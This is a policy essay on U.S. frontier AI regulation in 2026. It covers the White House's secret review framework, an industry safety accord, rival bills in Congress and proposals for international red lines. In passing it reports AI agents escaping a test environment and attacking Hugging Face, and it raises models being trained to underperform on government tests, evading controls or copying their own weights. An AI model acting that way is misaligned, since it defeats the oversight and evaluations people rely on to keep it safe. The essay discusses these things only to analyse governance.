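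The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and explicitly does not restrict them after release. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Officials may have thought restrictions after release pointless for that reason, but it is also an argument for reviewing open models before release. The Berkeley group that recommended thresholds for intolerable risk wanted a wider safety margin for open models for the same reason. A developer could also avoid the review by giving its model away, although few companies would do that with their most valuable product.

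Companies that were not invited to the August meeting still did not know the rules. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller developers objected. Many of them will probably fall outside the framework because their models are less advanced, but they can't check that for themselves.

### De facto licensing

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Adam Conner makes the argument at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, the liberal think tank where he works. A licensing authority sets the standard a product must meet and decides when it may go on sale. Conner argues that the administration now does both for frontier models and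 also controls who gets them early. In his account, no single step created a licence, but the steps together amount to one.

The evidence comes mainly from two cases. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. In practice, it took both models off the market. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again.

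OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone two weeks later, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and OpenAI released the model generally on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Google also gave the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, in July, but this is much weaker evidence of licensing because the order openly provides for early access.

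The Anthropic case involved legal force, which came from export law and not from the order, while the OpenAI case involved only a request. Conner argues that OpenAI could not treat the request as optional because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, but it is an inference about OpenAI's motives, and a company might also agree to a short delay because it shares the government's concern. Both cases show that the administration was willing to hold models back, but because they came before the framework was finished, they don't show whether it has since made the administration's decisions more orderly.

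Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects to a president having this power without limits set by Congress. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, similarly criticizes the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency has to publish a draft, respond to comments and defend its reasons in court if someone sues.

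### Reasons for secrecy

The order classifies the benchmarking, and there are good reasons to do so. A published hacking test would reveal which techniques the NSA can recognize. Developers could also train a model to do badly on those tasks and escape the review.

That argument doesn't justify keeping the rest of the framework secret. Officials could withhold the test questions and still publish the definition of a covered model, the steps of the review and the grounds for asking a company to wait. The order doesn't classify the framework or require its release. In August, Forlini found it unclear whether the White House was protecting national security, avoiding input from outside experts or acting for some other reason.

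Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In September a group of advocates sent the president ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), in which they welcomed the administration's efforts to make AI safe and innovative but asked it to release the framework and develop it openly.

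Conner worries about favouritism. With no public rules for choosing trusted partners, an administration could give the Republican National Committee an advanced model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. It could also delay one company's model and approve a competitor's in which the president's family had invested. Nobody has reported either of these happening. But the administration's record already raises a question of equal treatment, because it imposed export controls on Anthropic but made a request of OpenAI. One possible reason is that Mythos was more dangerous than GPT-5.6. Another is that the administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over whether the company was a "supply chain risk". Outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

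### Who should have had criteria ready

OpenAI's June 26 announcement attributed the limited preview to the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the same explanation in a post, where he called the change "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with officials to reach general availability as fast as possible. Neither statement, as Conner quotes them, mentions a test that GPT-5.6 had failed or would have to pass.

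Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, blamed the government for what he called an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" of deciding which models to approve. In remarks to Politico that PYMNTS relayed, he argued that officials had dismissed the risks, so they had done "no preparatory work" and had not hired the experts they now needed.

Khan has a point, since the administration had taken office promising to stay out of the industry's way and had rescinded Biden-era requirements. But the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already tested models that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI submitted voluntarily, according to Taft. The government lacked a rule for turning test results into a decision, and more experts would not have produced one unless somebody with authority had also chosen an acceptable level of risk.

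The companies share the blame. Two years after promising in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk, OpenAI still had no figure or test for when its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm. An official trying to use the company's own criterion to judge GPT-5.6 would have found little to apply. Although OpenAI could fairly complain about the delay, it could not cite a published limit that its model clearly met.

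### Separating the standard from the test

Under the order, the NSA director sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider has both the expertise and the position to catch a mistake. Its two proposals are meant to base decisions on verifiable evidence rather than trust in institutions.

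Under the first option, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centers as independent assessors. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, as they do in the government's scheme for authorizing cloud services.

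In the hypothetical test with a threshold of 60, NSA staff might score a model at 55 and conclude that it is not covered. An assessor might give the model better software tools, repeat the test and get 68. The NSA would then have to explain which result it trusted. This kind of error is quite likely, because a model's abilities depend heavily on how testers prompt and equip it.

Under the second proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would consult the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. A company that runs part of the power grid could then check whether it qualifies, and a rejected applicant could ask which criterion it had failed. This would largely address Conner's concern about favouritism.

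The research centers would be more independent of developers than of the government, since the Defense Department pays for much of their work. Political pressure on evaluators is a concern. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which is supposed to be independent, to report informally to a White House office. The federation's proposals also would not supply the missing release rule. An assessor could establish that a model scores 68, but someone else would still have to decide how to act on that score.

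### The accord and its auditors

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a separate accord on the companies' own safety practices. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that the accord is less than 400 words and calls for "robust internal controls" in areas that include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The companies also promised to keep their AI from hacking other systems "in unintended ways", to hire independent auditors and to have a committee of each company's board review the auditors' reports.

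The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

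The auditors are to assess each company against its own controls and intentions. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes their task as assessing whether the controls work. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes it as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The "minimum internal standards" might eventually give auditors a firmer basis, but the word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own. The standards are also due a month after the auditors start, so an auditor may end up advising a client on the standards it will later use to audit that client.

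For the summer's hacking incidents, the designers' intentions are a fairly good criterion. OpenAI did not intend its agents to leave a test environment and attack Hugging Face, and an auditor could check whether its monitoring would now catch such behavior. The December statement focuses on this danger, with controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports.

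The criterion is much weaker for deliberate misuse. If the developer of the hypothetical virus model designed its filters to block 98% of harmful requests, an auditor can confirm that they work as intended, but the audit does not determine whether the other 2% is acceptable. Illinois's audits will have the same limitation, but they at least have a basis in law.

The accord has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), although Trump called it "morally binding". The companies had already adopted or promised some of its measures. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed for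 innovation, including innovation in safety. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is reasonable, but Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them.

The accord may still have some effect. Its text states that the steps may later become law, and a company that publicly claims to comply can face legal trouble if it doesn't. California's case against OpenAI relies partly on the company's public statements about its testing.

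### Speed against predictability

Case-by-case judgement let the administration act quickly. It restricted Anthropic's models within about two months of learning what Mythos could do, while California took a year after the veto of SB 1047 to enact a disclosure law. Officials could also lift a restriction once a company had improved its security, without waiting for a legislature to amend a threshold. This flexibility is very useful when a new model has an ability that rule-makers had not anticipated.

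Companies face uncertainty, which Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* attributes to intervention without clear rules. Suppose a developer loses $20 million for each month that a finished model sits unsold. A 13-day delay would cost it about $9 million, and a fixed 30-day review would cost $20 million. The developer could plan for either, but not for a delay of unknown length that depends on a standard it hasn't seen, and it may struggle to promise customers or investors a launch date. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

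Unpredictability can also make the public less safe. A developer that doesn't know which safeguards would satisfy the reviewers may wait for the government's reaction, or spend its effort on good relations with officials, instead of building safeguards during training.

Courts also decide negligence cases one at a time, and few people call that lawless. Judges publish their reasons, so later defendants can learn from earlier cases and higher courts can correct mistakes. The White House has published no reasons for its review decisions, so the one on GPT-5.6 gives other developers little guidance. Publishing even a short explanation of each restriction, with sensitive details removed, would gradually build a standard without anyone having to agree on a number first.

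Conner wants Congress to go further and let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. This would keep most of the speed of executive action. Congress would also have to set a legal standard, because a court reviewing a restriction needs one to assess the government's reasons.

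## Bills in Congress: three ways to define an acceptable model

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill, contains a legal standard of this kind. Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are good enough if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party.

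Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would have the government write safety standards and test models against them. The next day, Senator Adam Schiff announced a rival proposal, the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but none is law. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. The revised bill still relies on private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards, but Hashim and colleagues do not report whether it keeps the July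 definition of "good enough".

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The July text defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier draft from June, the Great American AI Act, did not require a single incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under that draft, thousands of small thefts by AI agents could have counted together as a catastrophe.

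A hypothetical model shows how the benefit test might work. In one year the model would bring $200 billion in benefits, but it has a 0.1% chance of causing 10 million deaths. The analyst values each death at $13 million, which is close to what the US Department of Transportation has used in recent years to decide whether safety measures are worth their cost. The expected loss is:

0.001 × 10,000,000 × $13 million = $130 billion.

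If the chance of disaster is 0.2%, the expected loss is $260 billion and the model fails. It passes only if the chance is below about 0.15%, or 1 in 650, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster precisely enough to say which side of that line a model is on.

The bill requires the analyst to consider the "probability and magnitude" of both benefits and risks but has no rule for combining them, so multiplying them is also the analyst's choice. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee proposed raising the number of deaths in a large accident to the power of 1.2. By that rule, 10 million deaths in one event would count as much as about 250 million separate deaths, and the model would fail the test by a factor of 16.

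The choice of baseline matters nearly as much. The bill does not specify one, so an analyst could compare the model with a world without it or with the model it replaces. If the older model already provides $180 billion of the benefits and half of the risk, the new one adds only $20 billion in benefits but $65 billion in expected losses.

The bill's comparison of benefits and harms is also uneven, because it doesn't define "benefits" and counts only catastrophic harms. If the model also causes $90 billion in fraud, lost privacy and other everyday harm, an analyst might subtract that from the benefits or leave it out.

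| How the analyst applies the test | Benefits | Risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies probability by deaths | $200 billion | $130 billion | Pass |
| Doubles the probability to 0.2% | $200 billion | $260 billion | Fail |
| Gives large accidents extra weight | $200 billion | $3.3 trillion | Fail |
| Compares with the previous model | $20 billion | $65 billion | Fail |
| Subtracts everyday harms from benefits | $110 billion | $130 billion | Fail |

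The bill treats risks from public information more carefully than many company frameworks do. It excludes these risks only if people can get the information from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model. This would make it harder for a developer to excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same one.

### Who takes the risk and who gets the benefit

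The $200 billion would go mostly to the developer, its customers and the people who gain from their work. The risk would fall on everyone, including people who never use the model. If all the victims were among the 340 million people in the United States, each resident would face a 1 in 34,000 chance of death that year, 29 times the limit of 1 in a million that many regulators use. If the danger were spread evenly over the world, each person's risk would be about 1 in 800,000, still slightly above that limit. The definition does not require that the people at risk share in the benefits or receive compensation.

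The US Food and Drug Administration also weighs benefits against risks when it decides whether to approve a drug. But the patient who might suffer the side effects is usually the one the drug might cure. Patients can also refuse the risk by not taking the drug, unlike people exposed to a pandemic.

There is still a good case for counting benefits. If the hypothetical model would prevent 20,000 deaths by speeding up medical research, compared with 10,000 expected deaths from catastrophe, a fixed limit that kept it off the market would result in more deaths than it prevented.

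The FRONTIER test sets no upper limit on risk. A model worth $2 trillion a year could carry a 1.5% chance of killing 10 million people and still pass. Some people would accept that tradeoff, but Raman and colleagues would not, because they hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk. Congress could keep the benefit test and add a limit on risk like the British nuclear regulator's.

Testing models one at a time can also approve a group of models whose combined risks outweigh their combined benefits. If five companies release nearly identical models, each can claim the full $200 billion, although the public would lose little if four of the models disappeared. The risks, however, may add up, especially the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. Five models that each have a 0.1% chance of causing the disaster would pass individually, but together they would bring an expected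 loss of about $650 billion, for benefits of not much more than $200 billion.

### How private verifiers would apply the test

The July bill assigns the judgment of adequacy to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies licensed by the government. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire one. A larger group of developers, starting at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending, would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. That audit resembles the one Illinois requires, but an IVO would also have to judge whether the framework is good enough.

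An organization applying for a license would submit a plan to a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security. The plan would have to set out the tests, metrics and methods the applicant proposes to use, how it would prescribe and check improvements, and how it would keep up with changes in the technology. The under secretary could grant a license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation.

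A licensed IVO would then report on its client at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will make any recommended changes, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether those actions are enough. The under secretary would receive the report immediately, and the developer's response and the IVO's opinion within 30 days. An IVO that later decides its approval no longer holds would have a week to report that.

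These reports would contain detailed assessments of the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards. The bill does not require them to include an estimate of the model's benefits, even though an IVO cannot apply the statutory definition without one. A verifier might employ excellent virologists and hackers and still not know whether a model will add $20 billion or $200 billion to the economy. It would probably have to rely on a forecast from its client, which has an obvious interest in a high figure.

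The consequences of failing the benefit test are also unclear. A developer could pay up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or respond to its reports. Failing the test is not on the list of violations, although the under secretary's regulations might make some corrective actions mandatory. So a developer could receive a bad report, publish it, promise improvements that its IVO considers inadequate, and keep selling the model unless the government has other grounds to act.

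### Regulatory markets

Before the bill, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had proposed licensing private regulators in "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set the goals of regulation and require companies to buy regulatory services from a licensed private regulator. These regulators would compete to find better or cheaper ways to meet those goals. Hadfield and Clark hoped this would draw on technical knowledge that officials lack without leaving companies to regulate themselves.

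California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have put a version of this into law. The original bill would have had the attorney general license private organizations to certify AI developers, and certification would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm from their models. The FRONTIER Act protects the verifier instead. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by its willful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is probably unavoidable, since no small firm could insure itself against 10 million deaths, but this protection makes the license the main way to hold a verifier to account.

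Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification of AI, thinks the bill "gets the fundamentals correct". It praises the bill for setting one public standard, letting verifiers compete to improve their methods, and allowing the government to revoke a verifier's license when its work fails in practice. This approach would suit a technology that changes quickly better than a testing method that Congress wrote into law.

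A regulatory market works only if government sets the outcome first. For self-driving cars, it could specify a maximum number of deaths per billion miles and let private regulators compete to achieve it. Officials could then count the deaths to see which regulators had succeeded. The FRONTIER Act sets an outcome, but so loosely that each verifier has to define part of it. One verifier might multiply the probability of an accident by the number of deaths and pass the hypothetical model, while another might give extra weight to large accidents and fail it. Both could reasonably claim to be applying the statute, and the developer could hire the one whose method it preferred.

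The under secretary could prevent this by rejecting weak plans or by using the power to set minimum requirements for assessments. Those requirements could include a common scale for probability and severity, so that "moderate" risk means the same thing to every IVO. But Congress would still have avoided deciding how much risk the public will bear, because the under secretary would decide that by choosing the scale and the passing mark. Leaving the choice to the under secretary may be better than leaving it to verifiers, because the under secretary has to consult the public on the regulations and answers to an elected government.

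### What revoking a license can achieve

The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified turned out not to meet the benefit standard. The IVO could keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the developer had ignored them. Other grounds for revocation include a misleading plan, a loss of independence and methods that new technology has made obsolete.

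This gives verifiers a reason to be strict despite commercial pressure to please clients. It works best for visible failures. If an IVO approves a company's containment and agents escape a month later, the under secretary has good evidence that the IVO missed something.

Catastrophes provide much less information. Suppose an IVO approves ten models, estimating that each has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, when the true chance is 1% each. There is still about a 90% chance that the year passes without a disaster. Conversely, a disaster would not prove the IVO wrong, because events with a 0.1% chance sometimes happen.

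The under secretary would therefore need other evidence, such as near misses and repeated tests, and the bill provides for both to some extent. It lets the under secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. It also counts any loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, which developers must report within 72 hours. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, but this rule almost certainly would have.

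*Congress moves at tech pace* describes the July text as "a visibility bill at heart", backed by strong enforcement powers. That is fair, since most of the duties concern what officials and the public get to know. Better information would make the benefit test easier to apply but would not settle the choices in the table above.

### "Imminent" risk and Anthropic's draft

Under a separate test in the July bill, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk".

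Read literally, a model could meet this test today even if the disaster were years away, because catastrophic risk already means a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. A court might read the test more narrowly, since the power is for emergencies. The test does not mention benefits, so a model could pass the IVO's benefit test and still be dangerous enough to suspend, or fail it and stay on the market because its danger is not imminent.

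The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out the limits on this power. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Congress would receive every order. A developer that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million a day. These limits are close to the safeguards Conner wants for the White House's power over new models. The emergency power would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so an administration could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as appears to have happened with Mythos.

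In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It too requires an "imminent" risk, but it has no benefit test. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

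Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would have to report any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay them, as long as payment didn't depend on the results. The evaluators would not need a license, and the government would have to prove the imminent risk in court, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

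Imminence concerns how soon a harm will happen, not how likely it is. Suppose a model has taught a terrorist group most of what it needs to make a virus, the group will take three years to finish it, and experts put the chance of an attack at 10%. Most people would consider that risk far too high, but a judge could reasonably decide that an attack three years away is not imminent. By the time the attack was imminent, withdrawing the model would not remove the knowledge the group had already gained.

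A high bar does protect companies from arbitrary bans. Anthropic had reason to want that protection after June, when the administration took the company's models off the market at short notice. An Anthropic spokesperson described the draft as "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June. Imminence is also a common condition for emergency powers elsewhere, and requiring it here would be less of a problem if ordinary rules dealt with slower dangers.

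In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The second claim is plausible if the draft would replace the broader powers that the administration has been using. Part of this criticism also applies to the July FRONTIER bill, which would likewise limit officials to a single emergency procedure, although it defines "imminent" more broadly. Stanciuc reports that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about Anthropic's draft, and that the company promised to rewrite part of it. That part would override some state laws, and Anthropic admitted that its wording was not precise enough.

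### Approval before release

The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would rely on independent verification organizations for testing.

Requiring approval changes what happens when experts disagree. If evaluators cannot tell whether the hypothetical model's chance of disaster is 0.1% or 0.2%, the July FRONTIER bill would normally leave it on sale while they argue, whereas a licensing system would keep it off the market. Keeping it off is safer if the true figure is 0.2%, but if it is 0.1%, each month of delay costs the public about $17 billion in benefits, assuming no other model could supply them.

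Licensing also makes the regulator responsible for every approval. If Congress will blame officials for a disaster but not for a medicine that arrives a year late, they may keep asking for more evidence. Critics of drug regulation have made this complaint for decades. A clear standard would help, because officials could cite it when approving a model and developers could cite it when challenging a refusal. Requiring approval doesn't by itself provide such a standard. If the agency had an unlimited right to refuse, licensing would be much like the present White House review, except that a statute would authorize it.

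### Government standards and limits on growth

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Its sponsors present this as an end to self-regulation. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says that "companies write their own rules while their own models break out of test environments". She says the emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, wants companies "to show they've done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use.

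A single government standard would stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier. But the government would need enough skilled staff to test every frontier model, and the EU's experience with a team of 36 suggests this would be hard. A single standard would also concentrate a lot of power in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose independence from the White House is already in doubt.

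| Proposal | Who tests the model | What counts as acceptable | How government can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed private verifiers | Anticipated benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Temporary order for "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Whatever earns approval | Refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators | Meets government safety standards | Block release, or issue an emergency order |
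| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators | No imminent risk of a listed catastrophe | Prove the imminent risk in court |

The SAFE draft is also the first of these bills to address the pace of AI progress. CAISI could require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to developing frontier models. Such a limit would give evaluators and the rest of society more time to find out whether a particular model is safe, without requiring anyone to decide that first. In the provision as Hashim and colleagues quote it, the companies would specify the bounds, so its effect would depend heavily on whether CAISI could reject lax ones.

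Capabilities are hard to measure well enough for this. Even with access to confidential data, Anthropic and METR could not agree on whether the pace of AI research had already doubled. Inputs such as computing power are easier to measure but may not reflect the danger. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power and algorithms each contribute a threefold gain, for a ninefold gain in total. A rule that let computing power grow by only 50% in a year would reduce the total to 4.5-fold. But if automated research doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, algorithms would improve ninefold, and the total gain would be 13.5-fold despite the rule.

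Another provision addresses automated research more directly by letting CAISI require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. An inspector would find it easier to check whether people had to approve each experiment than to measure progress, but an employee who approves 500 experiments a day would provide little meaningful oversight.

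### Making developers pay

The SAFE draft would also hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Under liability, Congress can let developers decide how much risk is acceptable, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. This could work well for an incident like the Hugging Face attack, because the victim could show what happened and what it cost, and OpenAI could easily afford to pay.

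Liability would work poorly for the hypothetical disaster. At $13 million each, 10 million deaths would cost $130 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy. A developer worth $1 trillion could lose at most that amount. With a 0.1% chance of disaster, its expected liability would be $1 billion, less than 1% of the $130 billion in expected harm. It would therefore have far too little financial incentive to reduce the risk, even if it were certain to lose in court. The word "unintended" may also exclude some deliberate misuse, since a model that helps a terrorist is doing what its user asked.

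Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's slow timetable its biggest weakness. The commerce secretary would gain emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Developers now replace their leading models within months, so the standards would first apply to models that nobody has yet built. But an agency that has to hire evaluators, write standards and consult the public could hardly be ready much sooner.

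### One federal test or several

The July FRONTIER bill would have barred states from imposing new requirements on frontier developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent verification or incident reporting. It targeted laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. Representative Scott Peters, a sponsor, welcomed uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws while imposing a duty of care on developers (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

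The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) had argued that Congress should not pass the June draft as written. But it thought a similar bill that overrode fewer state laws and gave the federal government somewhat stronger powers would be "an excellent first step". By December the debate had moved beyond that proposal, and none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The 25 attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September had asked for this.

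If a federal law used the benefit test and barred states from adding their own tests, a model could pass at any level of risk if its benefits were large enough. If the law didn't bar state tests, a state could adopt a fixed limit, such as a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths, or revive the ban on unreasonable risk that Newsom vetoed. Developers would then face more legal uncertainty and might have to satisfy several tests at once. Few could afford to leave California, so its definition of an acceptable model might end up applying nationwide.

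## Red lines, bans and human control as goals

Some campaigners want to start with the outcomes that nobody wants rather than argue over how much AI risk is acceptable. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety, said in September 2025 that even nations with no shared plan for AI "must at least agree on what AI must never do", as quoted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025). An AI red line is a capability, behaviour or use of AI that governments prohibit whatever its benefits.

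### Agreement without a shared theory

In the 1990s, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this kind of politics "incompletely theorized agreements". People can agree on a decision without agreeing on the reasons for it. In one of Sunstein's examples, some people want to protect endangered species because they think humans owe it to nature, others because ecosystems need them, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine, yet they can all vote for the same law. The losers in such a vote have lost one decision, but nobody has officially declared their whole outlook wrong.

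Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy. They were concerned about a split between researchers who study the "near-term" effects of AI and those who worry about the "long-term" ones, and proposed that the two groups cooperate on selected policies while keeping their own views. In their summary for *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), they add that the real disagreements do not divide neatly into two camps. That makes cooperation easier, because people who disagree on one issue may agree on another.

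A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is a good candidate for a red line because people can support it without agreeing on why. A pacifist might see it as a small step towards disarmament, a general might believe that officers should give the orders, and a researcher might worry that a faulty model could end civilization.

The missing reasons matter when an unexpected case comes up. Suppose two legislators vote to forbid AI from copying itself. One fears a model that nobody can shut down, and the other fears the theft of valuable software. Then a hospital asks to let its AI start copies of itself on backup servers during power cuts. The second legislator has no objection, since the hospital owns the servers, but the first is alarmed. The text of the ban won't settle whether the hospital may do this unless its drafters anticipated such a case.

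Agreement also weakens when a ban means giving up something valuable. An honest company loses very little if AI is forbidden to design biological weapons, until the same ability turns out to speed up vaccine research. The parties then have to decide whether they really meant to forbid that ability "whatever its benefits".

Sunstein also described the reverse case, in which people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. Constitutions contain many principles like this, such as freedom of speech, and courts spend decades working out what they require. They are easy to agree to, but an inspector can do little with them until someone has decided how they apply in some specific cases.

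### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Segerie was announcing the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people and 70 organizations signed. The Verge reported in *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* that the signatories included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable" red lines with robust enforcement.

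The call does not commit its signatories to any particular line. According to the Wikipedia article *Global call for AI red lines*, the possibilities it raises include bans on lethal autonomous weapons, self-replicating AI, the use of AI in nuclear warfare, social scoring, mass surveillance and AI that impersonates people. Leaving the list open probably made it easier to recruit former heads of state and employees of AI companies, but it left all the hard bargaining to governments.

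Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. On November 30, 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still calling on nations to "urgently come together", and he hopes for an agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), his government also wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Slow diplomacy will therefore delay Britain's domestic rules too. Some of the suggested lines do exist in regional law. The EU's AI Act, for example, has banned certain kinds of social scoring since February 2025, before the call was made.

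### Two red lines and an inspector

Suppose governments adopted two of the suggested red lines, which forbid an AI to copy itself to another computer without permission or to pose as a human being.

An inspector would have a fair chance of detecting the first violation, because a large model is a very large file. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fill a terabyte. Sending them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes more than two hours, which should be visible in the network logs. Finding the weights on a stranger's server would be nearly conclusive evidence.

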